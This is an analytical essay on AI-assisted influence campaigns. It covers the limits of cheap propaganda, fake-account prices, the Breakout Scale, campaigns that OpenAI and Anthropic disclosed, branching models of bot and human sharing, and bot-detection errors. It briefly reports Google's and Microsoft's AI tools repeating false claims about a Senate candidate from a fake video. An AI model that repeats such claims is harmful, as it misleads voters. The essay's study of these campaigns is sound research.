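Some researchers think finding an audience has always been the main difficulty for influence campaigns. Operators could already write more propaganda than anyone would read, so software that writes it for almost nothing doesn't help them much. A planted web page, for example, can affect the resident only if she asks a chatbot about her water bill, and the water company can't make her ask. If these researchers are right, AI-written campaigns need people to pass their messages on as much as older campaigns did.

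### More text for the same readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. They answered fears that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each reader.

They argued that producing more falsehood would not increase demand for it, because the internet already held far more than people wanted. Most users saw little of it, and the minority who consumed a lot did so because it suited their politics or because they distrusted mainstream news. On quality, they argued that people had been able to make convincing fakes with photo-editing software for decades, yet crude material, such as a real photograph with a false caption, often worked well enough. They also found little evidence that a personalised political message works much better than a good general one, and a tailored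 message still has to reach the right person.

The argument about reach has held up better than the argument about quality. The AI persuaders that beat champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not exist in 2023. The scepticism about tailoring still looks reasonable, though, since personalised replies did barely better than other AI-written replies on Reddit. Simon and Altay returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that AI had affected the many national elections of 2024 far less than people had predicted, partly because changing many voters' minds is difficult with any technology. As the title suggests, they did not rule out larger effects later.

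In the 2026 Lawfare article, DiResta questions whether campaigns influence public opinion, which is different from arguing that they struggle to reach people. A campaign could reach millions of people without influencing many of them. The article also begins with Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, work that has little to do with mass-produced posts.

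The six Rybar tweets generated from a single prompt are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same software wrote them all. OpenAI attributed the huge gap in their views mainly to follower counts, and the account with the most-viewed tweet had an audience while the account with the least-viewed one did not. Followers may not explain the whole gap, because the most-viewed tweet got roughly one view for every four followers and the least-viewed got roughly one for every fifteen.

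How much cheap text helps also depends on what else a campaign has to pay for. If writing takes up a share s of the budget and AI makes it free, the same money pays for

1/(1 − s)

times as much campaign. That is 1.25 times as much if s is 20%, and five times as much if s is 80%. Wages may well have been the largest cost for an employer like the Internet Research Agency, with its hundreds of paid bloggers, so "text was never scarce" is probably too strong for that kind of campaign. But five times as many posts do not bring five times as many readers if the accounts have no followers.

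### What accounts cost, and what an audience costs

Fake accounts are also cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which the University of Cambridge launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge to get one past the text-message check that many platforms use. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan.

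At the American price, verifying a thousand accounts costs $260. IntelEye's co-founder said only about a tenth of the accounts his firm bought had worked. At that failure rate, a working American account would cost $2.60, still less than an hour's wages for the people who used to run such accounts.

These prices are for an empty account, without followers, the months of ordinary posts that make a persona believable, or the internet connections that hide the operator's location. The Cambridge researchers also found that prices for Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by an average of 12% and 15%, respectively, in the month before a national election. Both apps can show a user's phone number, so an operator needs local numbers. The increases suggest that campaigns buy accounts for elections, but their small size suggests that sellers can easily find more.

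Fake reactions cost even less. In the NATO centre's test, €252 bought about 99,000 of them. RT allegedly spent nearly $10 million secretly funding American commentators whose audiences already trusted them. One scheme doesn't establish a market price, and RT may have overpaid, but the difference is what one would expect if real audiences are scarce and everything else is cheap.

### The Breakout Scale

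AI companies usually report a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence campaigns who later joined OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the material has travelled |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, inside one community |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without breakout, or breaks out on one |
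| 3 | It appears on several platforms and real users there take it up |
| 4 | News organisations outside social media repeat it |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person amplifies it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Dana's post would be in Category 2 once Marek and his friends had shared it on one platform. If the radio host read it out on air as a genuine complaint, it would move to Category 4.

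The scale records what kinds of places the material reached, not how many people saw it or whether it persuaded them. A story in a local paper with 900 readers can score higher (4) than a post that two million people see on a single platform (2).

None of the first five AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI disclosed, in May 2024, scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

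### Campaigns with few outside readers

The first large AI-assisted botnets that researchers described were on Twitter. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Yang and Menczer identified 1,140 accounts that seemed to use ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency websites, and named the network fox8 after one of the sites. The accounts replied to and retweeted one another. They were detectable because they posted the chatbot's refusals, which included the phrase "as an AI language model".

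The 686 accounts that Clemson University found in 2024 posted about 190 times each. Many of their posts were replies to other people, which put them in front of those people's audiences.

Later campaigns also struggled to reach real people. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign named after China's territorial claim in the South China Sea and the long dashes in its AI-written posts. The operators attacked Vietnam's environmental record, the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists. Often the only replies and reposts came from the campaign's own accounts. In one case, one of these accounts insulted two activists and another defended them.

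The table covers that campaign and others that AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The first seven rows come from OpenAI, and the last three come from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report.

| Campaign | Size | What the operators used AI for | Response | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-emdash Line, from China | Bulk posts on X, with some on Instagram and TikTok | Posts, research, advice on gaining followers | Minimal or none | 2 |
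| Data Center Bandwagon, from China | A set of apparently fake X accounts | Comments, comic strips, code | No meaningful breakout | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs, from China | A set of apparently fake X accounts | Comments, cartoons | Little or none | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, from Russia | A fake institute and about a dozen Telegram channels | Promotional posts, replies, logos | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most channels | Low 3 |
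| Dark Clark, from Russia | A front think tank in Latin America | Mostly internal reports; some forged documents | Press stories in Peru and Poland; a politician's reaction | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, from Iran: articles | Seven invented authors, almost 100 articles | Polishing articles, pitching to editors | Publication in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines: comments | Batches in English and Persian | Comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
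| French advertising agency's news sites | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles, more than 320 X accounts | Writing and rewriting articles | Little observable | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Building the software, rewriting news, inventing dossiers | No evidence of breakout | 2 |
| Radio campaign in the Central African Republic | An FM station and Telegram channels | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily broadcasts; local outlets carried the material | 4 |

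Having more posts and accounts does not seem to have helped campaigns much. The French agency had one of the largest operations in the table and the Malaysian platform had about a thousand accounts, yet neither scored above 2. The campaigns that scored 4 or 5 used outlets that already had readers or listeners.

The operators' requests for help also suggest that reaching real people is still the hard part. They already had plenty of posts and were looking for an audience, or for someone who had one. The Nine-emdash team asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people to post about a hashtag. The team behind the data centre posts wrote a plan for Facebook that combined ordinary posts with paid advertisements. Its members also posed as immigrants and wrote to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer, to urge them to talk about America's failings.

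But some operators may not need a real audience. Anthropic traced the Malaysian platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The software managed fake accounts, and its dashboard let users set how many artificial views each target should get. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. A client who sees such numbers might be satisfied even if no voter has seen the posts. Similarly, workers who must report 20 posts a day to a manager may not need anyone to read them. Campaigns with no readers can therefore continue for years, so their persistence is poor evidence that they work.

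### More posts as more chances

Cheap text could still help by giving a campaign more chances. If each post independently has a chance q of breaking out, the chance that at least one of N posts does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

With q at one in 10,000, a campaign that publishes 1,000 posts has about a 10% chance of at least one breakout, and one that publishes 50,000 has a more than 99% chance. A campaign may need only one breakout, so it can succeed even if most of its posts fail.

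The French agency's network provides a rough test. Anthropic found no evidence of breakout from at least 8,913 articles. That result is compatible with a chance of one in 10,000 per article, but if the articles were independent, it would probably rule out a chance much above one in 3,000. They were not independent, because all of them appeared on new sites without established readers and many were versions of the same story. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Publishing a story on seventy unknown sites gives it far fewer than seventy independent chances of breakout.

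Anthropic also says that it stopped the network before it could build an audience, so the test ended early.

### Campaigns that used somebody else's audience

The Russian state-media workers in Anthropic's report did not need to build an audience. They used Claude to produce articles, captions and scripts for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT, which already had channels and viewers. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, for example, turned local news and polls into Russian-language articles. One post that Anthropic could match to Claude's output had about 2,000 views on Telegram, while other material went out on air. Claude let one person do more work, but the outlets would have had material to broadcast without it.

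The radio campaign in the Central African Republic is similar. Its Category 4 rating rests partly on daily broadcasts by Radio Lengo Songo, a station that Russia's Wagner Group created and funded in 2017. The campaign effectively controls the station, so these broadcasts aren't a breakout in the sense of outsiders taking up the material. Local news outlets also carried the stories, which is better evidence for the rating.

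Building a respectable front from nothing seems to work less well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined, all credited to experts by the International Burke Institute, were copied from elsewhere. The institute's website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, adds that the institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. Most of the institute's posts still got few views. Brandt considers the infrastructure more notable than the reach, and OpenAI points out that operators could scale up such assets over time.

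OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two campaigns that did better. The Iranian one is especially useful because its operators tried two methods with the same chatbot. They generated batches of social media comments, which few people answered, and wrote to editors as seven invented journalists. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of their articles. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers.

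That doesn't mean two million people read the articles. At least one fake author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can publish without review. Other articles did get past editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News finding that Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors.

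This case is the best argument against the claim that AI-written text changes little. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian campaign would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier. Better writing can get a campaign past editors who would reject clumsy English, and so reach their readers. The same operators gained very little from being able to write thousands of comments.

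The Russian campaign, Dark Clark, depended less on AI. Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they said they had emailed schools in Lima under the name of the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events had taken place. A Polish outlet also covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

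A school, two news outlets and a politician relayed the story, and a count of reshares would miss almost all of that. The campaign was the first that OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against accepting their claims. A politician with those views might have made a similar proposal without the Peruvian story.

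Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that, of the 30 covert campaigns OpenAI had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This fits the view that reaching real people is still the hard part, but some of the pattern comes from the scale used to rate reach, because any story that a news organisation repeats scores at least 4, however few people read it.

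Another reason not to generalise from the successes is that two of the three campaigns that scored 4 or more may be the work of one experienced group. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, a Russian organisation that reports describe as a successor to the Wagner Group's influence work. Anthropic linked the man behind the radio campaign to the same organisation.

### Campaigns that nobody caught

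All of these cases come from operators who were caught. Suppose 100 campaigns are running, of which 90 fail and 10 spread widely. If investigators catch half of the failures but only one of the successes, the public record shows 45 failures and one success, so the success rate looks like 2% when it is 10%. If they instead catch nine failures and five successes, the rate looks like 36%.

AI companies find campaigns through what operators type into a chatbot, often before anyone has seen the posts. Anthropic says it stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so it is unclear how many would have stayed small if left alone. The Nine-emdash campaign is a partial check on this, because some of its X accounts stayed active after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. However, those X accounts had not become hard to spot, since the Philippine news site Philstar found them independently.

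Careless operators are also easier to catch. The Nine-emdash accounts used stock photographs and default usernames, and the fox8 accounts posted error messages. An operator who avoids these mistakes may be better at finding an audience too.

On the other hand, a campaign that spreads widely attracts journalists and academic investigators. The network behind the fake video of Evin Prison is an example. It seems to belong in Category 5 because a foreign minister shared the video, unless the minister was part of the campaign. It isn't in the table because neither AI company disclosed it, so the table is a poor guide to how often AI-assisted campaigns succeed.

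The companies also rate their own cases. It isn't obvious which way they would lean, because a low rating suggests that their product did little harm, while a high one shows that their investigators catch serious threats. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026, since one criticised AI data centres and the other was connected to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI could have exaggerated their effectiveness, but it reported little engagement and no meaningful breakout. Outsiders can check the examples a company publishes, but they can't search its records for campaigns it overlooked or posts it failed to match.

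Open models are a larger gap, because a company can see what people do with its own chatbot but not what they do with a model on their own computers. OpenAI found it ironic that the June campaigns used American AI to produce their posts about American AI, and noted that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open models that operators run themselves. The teams that still logged in to ChatGPT through VPNs may not have been typical. The 2024 network that Clemson studied had already used both an open model and OpenAI's, and the agent campaigns that The New York Times described all ran on open models. Even an operator who uses commercial chatbots may divide the work among several. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that used other companies' tools to make its videos.

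Brandt wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies do, because AI companies see activity that platforms and governments may miss. These reports would make it easier to compare campaigns over time, but they would leave out anyone who runs an open model.

Likes, replies and reshares also miss some of a campaign's reach. The French agency designed its articles to raise its sites in search results, so the response on X may not show how many people found them through a search engine. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a Clemson study of invented stories about Ukraine's president, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread. The study followed the stories from social media into Google searches. People who search for a rumour have heard of it, even if they don't share or believe it.

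Chatbots can add readers in the same way. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video's view count would not include people who read the accusation in a chatbot's answer.

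## Why counting shares and removing accounts give different answers

Researchers who agree on every fact about a campaign can still disagree about whether bots or people did more to spread it, because "doing more" can mean at least four things:

- Share of posts: how many of the posts and reshares a group made.
- Share of views: how many of the views went to that group's posts and reshares.
- Removal: how much of the spread would disappear without the group.
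- The gap: how much of the difference between the spread of false and true news the group explains.

Much of the dispute that began in 2018 comes from setting an answer on one of these measures against an answer on another.

Bots' share of posts is the easiest measure to calculate, since it takes only a list of posts and a way to sort the accounts. But people often use it to support claims about things it doesn't measure. *AI-driven disinformation*, a policy review, cites findings that bots can be 66 times as active as ordinary users and that they produced nearly a third of the content in some heated discussions. It then warns that this volume of posts can crowd out factual information. That may be true, but crowding out depends on what people see, and the figures cover only what bots posted.

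### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how far apart the measures can be. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real campaign.

Suppose that automated accounts publish S seed posts, that only people reshare them, and that each share leads to r further reshares on average, with r below 1. The seed posts bring Sr reshares, those bring Sr² more, and so on. The total is

S + Sr + Sr² + … = S/(1 − r).

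People make everything except the seed posts, which works out as a fraction r of the total.

*A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) adds up the generations of a retweet cascade in the same way, and *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) still uses this approach to describe the early spread of fake news. In the 2026 model, r is the number of people each spreader contacts multiplied by the chance that a contact passes the story on. If 200 people see each share and 0.4% of them reshare it, r is 0.8. A high r can therefore mean that people are keen to share a story or that the feed shows it to many people.

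The table compares a campaign that publishes a few posts people like with one that publishes many posts people mostly ignore.

| | 100 seed posts, r = 0.8 | 10,000 seed posts, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 500 | 10,526 |
| Shares by people | 400 (80%) | 526 (5%) |
| Total without the seed posts | 0 | 0 |
| Total after halving S | 250 | 5,263 |
| Total after halving r | 167 | 10,256 |
| Shares by people after halving S | 200 | 263 |
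| Shares by people after halving r | 67 | 256 |

In the 100-post campaign, people did 80% of the sharing. Removing them would eliminate that 80%, but removing the automated accounts would eliminate all of it. The two effects add up to 180% because 400 of the shares needed both a seed post from an automated account and people willing to pass it on. A count assigns each of those 400 shares to one group, while a removal test counts it toward both. Science News wrote of the Indiana study that bots strike a match and people fan the flames. When spread depends on both groups in this way, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it the bots caused.

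*#DebateNight* (2018), a study of bots during the first US presidential debate of 2016, tried to divide the credit more fairly by crediting each tweet with the retweets it led to, directly or indirectly, and weighting each possible chain by its probability. This is a sensible way to compare two accounts, but it doesn't divide the total between two groups. In the 100-post campaign, each seed post and each human reshare would get credit for five shares on average, counting itself, so the credits for 500 shares would add up to about 2,500.

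The removal figures also assume that nobody else would have posted the same thing. If residents had written 20 similar complaints about their water bills without any campaign, and people had reshared them at the same rate, 100 shares would remain.

### When r matters more than S

For small changes, the effect on the total T is

(change in T)/T ≈ (change in S)/S + [r/(1 − r)] × (change in r)/r.

A 1% cut in S always lowers the total by 1%. A 1% cut in r lowers it by about r/(1 − r) per cent, which is 4% when r is 0.8 and about 0.05% when r is 0.05. A small percentage cut in r therefore lowers the total more than the same percentage cut in S only when r is above one half.

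The threshold is higher for large cuts. Halving r reduces the total more than halving S does only if r is above two-thirds.

The result is different if only the shares made by people matter. Their number is Sr/(1 − r), and a 1% cut in r lowers it by about 1/(1 − r) per cent, which is always more than 1%. In the 10,000-post campaign, halving r barely changes the total but cuts people's shares from 526 to 256, slightly more than halving S would. Someone who wants to reduce the total volume of propaganda and someone who wants to reduce how much of it people pass on could therefore recommend opposite measures for the same campaign.

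Measured reshare rates have been both above and below one half. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga et al., 2020) reconstructed cascades from two sets of tweets. Each retweet led to an average of 0.46 further retweets among tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage, and 0.90 among October 2010 tweets containing links. By the formula, a 1% cut in r would have lowered the total by about 0.9% in the Irish data and 9% in the other set. The 0.90 may be too high because the sampling favoured links with large cascades. Neither set was a collection of propaganda, so these figures don't show whether r is above or below one half in a typical influence campaign.

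### Posts that few people see

The model treats all shares as equal, although some reach far more people than others. Suppose 1,000 automated posts get 50 views each and 10 human reshares get 20,000 views each. The reshares make up 1% of the posts but get 200,000 of the 250,000 views, or 80%. But if those ten people were resharing the automated posts, removing the automated accounts would remove all 250,000 views.

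Researchers without view counts often use follower counts instead. *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025) estimates the exposure of a set of tweets by adding up how many followers each tweet's author had when posting it. This method counts a person ten times if they follow ten of the authors, and it assumes that an account's followers see its posts. Views per follower varied widely among the six Rybar tweets, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

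Deleted or hidden posts are another problem. Science Media Center's *Social Bots verbreiten zu viel Desinformation* quotes an expert who pointed out that the interface used in the Indiana study supplied unfiltered tweets. Twitter could later have limited the visibility of tweets that bots had amplified, so the bots' 31% of tweets might have received a smaller share of the views. X now records how often users see a post, and Li and Gao used those figures for 18,884 tweets to check how their simulated feed allocated views. Researchers outside the company could not easily have done the same for tweets from 2016.

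Seeing a post may affect people even when nobody reshares it. *AI-driven disinformation* describes a familiarity effect, in which repeated exposure alone can lead people to accept a false claim. If so, the 10,000-post campaign could do some harm through its automated posts alone, as long as people saw them.

### Where the two 2018 studies fit

The MIT study's main claim is about the gap in spread between false and true news. The Indiana study's main claims are about the share of posts that come from automated accounts and the effect of removing those accounts. Each study also contains some evidence on the other's subject.

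| Measure | MIT study | Indiana study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | Likely bots started 28% of false cascades and 24% of true ones | Likely bots posted 31% of tweets linking to low-credibility articles |
| Share of views | Not measured | Not measured |
| Removal | Without likely bots, the average cascade was smaller for both false and true news | Removing likely bots reduced the spread, but removing influential accounts reduced it faster |
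| The gap | False news still spread further after the team removed likely bots | Low-credibility articles and fact-checks were about equally popular |

The percentages of cascades that bots started come from comparing counts in the MIT supplement. Vosoughi and colleagues had 101,179 false cascades with all accounts included, and 73,294 after they dropped every cascade that a likely bot had started. For true cascades, the counts were 28,985 and 22,121. Likely bots were 13.2% of the accounts, so they started about twice as many cascades as one would expect from their share of accounts. This is surprisingly close to the Indiana results, given that people cite the MIT study as evidence that bots hardly matter.

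Both studies can be right because the size of cascades and the number of cascades can change independently. In the model, the average cascade has 1/(1 − r) shares, which doesn't depend on S, the number of seed posts. If r is 0.8 for false stories and 0.6 for true ones, the average cascades have 5 and 2.5 shares. If bots double the number of seed posts for both kinds of story, they double the total sharing of both, but the average false cascade is still twice as big as the average true one. Removing the bots would then halve total sharing without narrowing the gap in average cascade size.

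Juul and Ugander traced the MIT gap to a difference in r. Their finding, too, is about the gap and does not show how many of the cascades bots started.

The MIT team's removal test doesn't show how much sharing depended on bots, because it reports averages for the cascades that remained. When the team removed cascades started by bots, it dropped 27,885 false ones, along with any human retweets in them. Those cascades no longer counted towards the average, so their removal doesn't show up as a loss of spread. Measuring the dependence on bots would require the total number of shares before and after the removal.

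The Indiana data had no gap like the one in the MIT data. Shao and colleagues found that low-credibility articles were almost indistinguishable in popularity from fact-checks. They attributed this partly to bots, which they argued had amplified the low-credibility articles enough to match the fact-checks. This implies that fact-checks would have been more popular than low-credibility articles without bots, but the study didn't test that. Fact-checks are also a poor substitute for true news in general, since many people who share a false story would have no interest in a correction.

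Not every dataset shows a gap between reposts of true and false information. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers*, a study of vaccine posts on a Taiwanese forum, found almost identical averages of 2.39 reposts for true threads and 2.33 for misinformation. After the researchers split the misinformation into types and adjusted for other factors, propaganda got about twice as many reposts as true information, and disinformation got about half as many. If the gap can disappear or reverse depending on the categories used, a group's share of it isn't stable.

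Shao and colleagues gave two reasons why the 2018 results are compatible. One is that fact-checkers had examined the MIT stories but only a minority of the Indiana articles. This explanation is reasonable because bots might be especially active in promoting articles too obscure for fact-checkers to examine.

The other criticism, that the MIT analysis did not consider bots that reshare links people posted first, is only partly fair. When the MIT team removed likely bots, it also removed those bots' reshares of human posts. But it kept people who had seen a human's post only through a bot's reshare, so it could have missed some of the spread bots caused in the middle of a chain of reshares.

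One team measured a gap and the other measured total spread, which seems to matter more than either reason. Their conclusions would be compatible even if both teams had used the same stories and tracked every bot perfectly.

### What AI could change

AI could increase S by making seed posts cheaper to produce. If a campaign goes from 100 seed posts to 1,000 and r stays at 0.8, total shares rise from 500 to 5,000, and shares by people rise from 400 to 4,000. People share ten times as much propaganda, but their proportion of the sharing is still 80%. An unchanged proportion in a future study would therefore not be evidence that AI had changed little.

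It could also raise r, by producing posts that more people want to pass on or by finding people who are more likely to share them. The effect depends on where r starts. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total without any more seed posts, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.1 adds less than 6%. But r could fall if people become more suspicious of posts from strangers.

Or AI-run accounts could add fake shares that no person sees. If they add 2,000 to the 100-post campaign, the total rises to 2,500 and the proportion from people falls from 80% to 16%. Bots now account for most of the count, but people have seen and shared no more than before, so removing all 2,000 fake shares would not change the real audience.

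That changes if the platform's ranking software counts fake shares as popularity and shows the posts to more people. The fake shares then raise r, and removing them would reduce human sharing too. A list of who shared what doesn't show which of these happened, as with the twenty fake reshares of Dana's post.

### Where the model goes wrong

The worst simplification is using a single value of r. In *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019) criticize many studies for neglecting how much infectiousness varies between pieces of information. They estimated infectiousness from the early part of each cascade and better predicted which cascades would go viral.

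r varies widely between cascades. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) estimated its equivalent for cascades in three datasets. In two, the most common value was around 0.2, with a long tail of higher values. The third, which included tweets about YouTube videos, had a second cluster around 1.5. The formula no longer works above 1, because each share produces more than one other and the story keeps growing until few new people are left to reach.

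An average hides this. Suppose that 90 of a campaign's 100 seed posts have an r of 0.2 and the other ten have an r of 0.95. The average r is 0.275, which suggests about 138 shares in total. The actual total is about 313, and the ten successful posts and their reshares account for nearly two-thirds of it. Removing half of the seed posts could therefore cut the total by 20% to 80%, depending on which posts are removed.

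Seed posts also differ from later shares in how many reshares they draw. Gleeson and colleagues found that original tweets drew more retweets than the retweets themselves did, partly because their data left out originals that nobody had retweeted. A campaign's seed posts probably draw fewer reshares than later shares do, because few people follow its fake accounts. Suppose that 10,000 seed posts get only 100 reshares from people, but that each of those reshares has an r of 0.8. People then make 500 of the 10,500 shares, about the same proportion as the 526 of 10,526 in the table. But the table describes a story that hardly anyone wants to share, whereas in this example people share the story eagerly once it comes from someone they follow, and the campaign's only difficulty is reaching them.

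Even for one post, r might change as a cascade goes on. Liang (2021) argues in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* that as a cascade deepens, one sharer's influence on the next weakens and the similarity between them matters more. Gleeson and colleagues found that the average number of further retweets stayed roughly constant after the first generation. Both could be true, because r counts reshares regardless of their cause.

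Campaigns also spread their seed posts out over time. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which models the popularity of online videos, separates outside promotion from the audience's own reaction and argues that most items depend on a continuing mixture of the two. An operator can keep adding seed posts whenever interest fades, so a story with a low r might appear to be spreading by itself.

Finally, r may depend on S. Gleeson and colleagues found that their data best fitted a model in which users who follow more accounts are less likely to retweet any particular message, because their attention is limited. A campaign that fills people's feeds could therefore make each of its own messages less likely to be reshared. In an extreme case, doubling S from 100 to 200 might halve r from 0.8 to 0.4, and the total would fall from 500 to 333. Few campaigns make up enough of anyone's feed for that to happen.

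The experiment by Mønsted and colleagues suggests the opposite, because people seemed more likely to share a hashtag after seeing it from several accounts. If doubling S from 100 to 200 raised r from 0.8 to 0.9, the total would rise from 500 to 2,000. Removing half of the 200 seed posts would then cut the total by three-quarters.

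## Whether anyone can tell automated accounts from people

Before researchers can measure how much automated accounts contribute to the spread of a story, they have to decide which accounts are automated. Nobody can check millions of accounts by hand, so most studies have used software. The MIT team classified 13% of accounts as automated and the Indiana team 6%, both using a program called Botometer with a threshold of 0.5.

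### How Botometer scored accounts

*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes a later version of the program than the one the 2018 studies used. For each account, the program downloaded the latest 200 tweets and other people's tweets that mentioned the account. It turned these into more than 1,000 numbers, such as the account's age, the length of its screen name and how many adjectives it used. The program had learned a large set of rules from accounts already labeled human or bot. Each rule assigned the new account to the group it resembled more, and these results determined a score between 0 and 1.

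An account that scores 0.7 looks more like a bot than one that scores 0.3, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the account is a bot. Accounts that mix human and automated behaviour tend to score around 0.5. The most common threshold is also around 0.5, so it divides the accounts that are hardest to classify.

Yang and colleagues show that the threshold for counting an account as a likely bot can reverse a comparison, using tweets about Apple shares and two cryptocurrencies. With a threshold of 0.5, likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple. With a threshold of 0.7, the order reversed, because many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts that scored about 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets came from accounts that scored close to 1.

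### Few bots among many people

Even a good detector makes a lot of mistakes when bots are rare. Suppose that 600 of 10,000 accounts are automated, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of people:

| | Marked as bots | Marked as people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| People | 940 | 8,460 | 9,400 |
| Total | 1,480 | 8,520 | 10,000 |

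A study using this detector would report that 15% of the accounts were bots, when the true figure is 6%. Almost two-thirds of the accounts it labeled as bots would belong to people. If none of the accounts were bots, it would still label 1,000 of them as bots.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them. If q is the share of accounts that the detector flags, t the share of bots it catches and f the share of people it wrongly flags, the true share of bots is

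(q − f)/(t − f).

The estimated share of bots is (0.148 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 6%. This estimate is very sensitive to f, the share of people the detector wrongly flags. If f is 12% instead of 10%, the same count gives an estimate of only 3.6%.

Botometer can't have mistaken as many as 10% of the people in the Indiana sample for bots, because it flagged only 6% of the accounts. An error rate of 5% would still mean that most of the 54 likely bots were people.

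How much detection errors distort the estimate of bots' share of posts depends on how often the wrongly flagged people post. If each bot in the example posts 20 times and each person twice, bots make 39% of the posts and the study finds 41%. But if the 940 wrongly flagged people post ten times each, the true share is 31% and the study finds 53%. The Indiana team's check found no link between activity and score, which makes this larger error somewhat less likely.

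Christian Grimme of the University of Münster raised a different problem in a 2018 comment for Science Media Center. Botometer considers what people post, so sharing dubious articles might itself raise someone's score. Some of the apparent bots could then be people whom the program flagged for what they shared.

### Critics who checked the flagged accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer mostly on easy cases. Their human accounts belonged to American and German politicians, and their bot accounts were mostly ones that identified themselves as bots. They also included a set of accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled. They collected scores for 4,134 accounts every day for three months in 2019, then reweighted the data so that bots made up 15%, an earlier estimate of the share across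 Twitter.

Botometer missed about 80% of the bots at a threshold of 0.76, which a study of German elections had used, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were people. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of people. When the people were all German politicians, they made up 76% of the flagged accounts. Scores also varied over the three months, with 27% of the newly collected bots scoring above 0.76 on some days and below it on others.

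Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that in April 2018, a month after the MIT study appeared, Botometer scored 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to the training data. They also argue that the usual method is circular, because researchers can set a low threshold if they expect many bots and a high one if they expect few.

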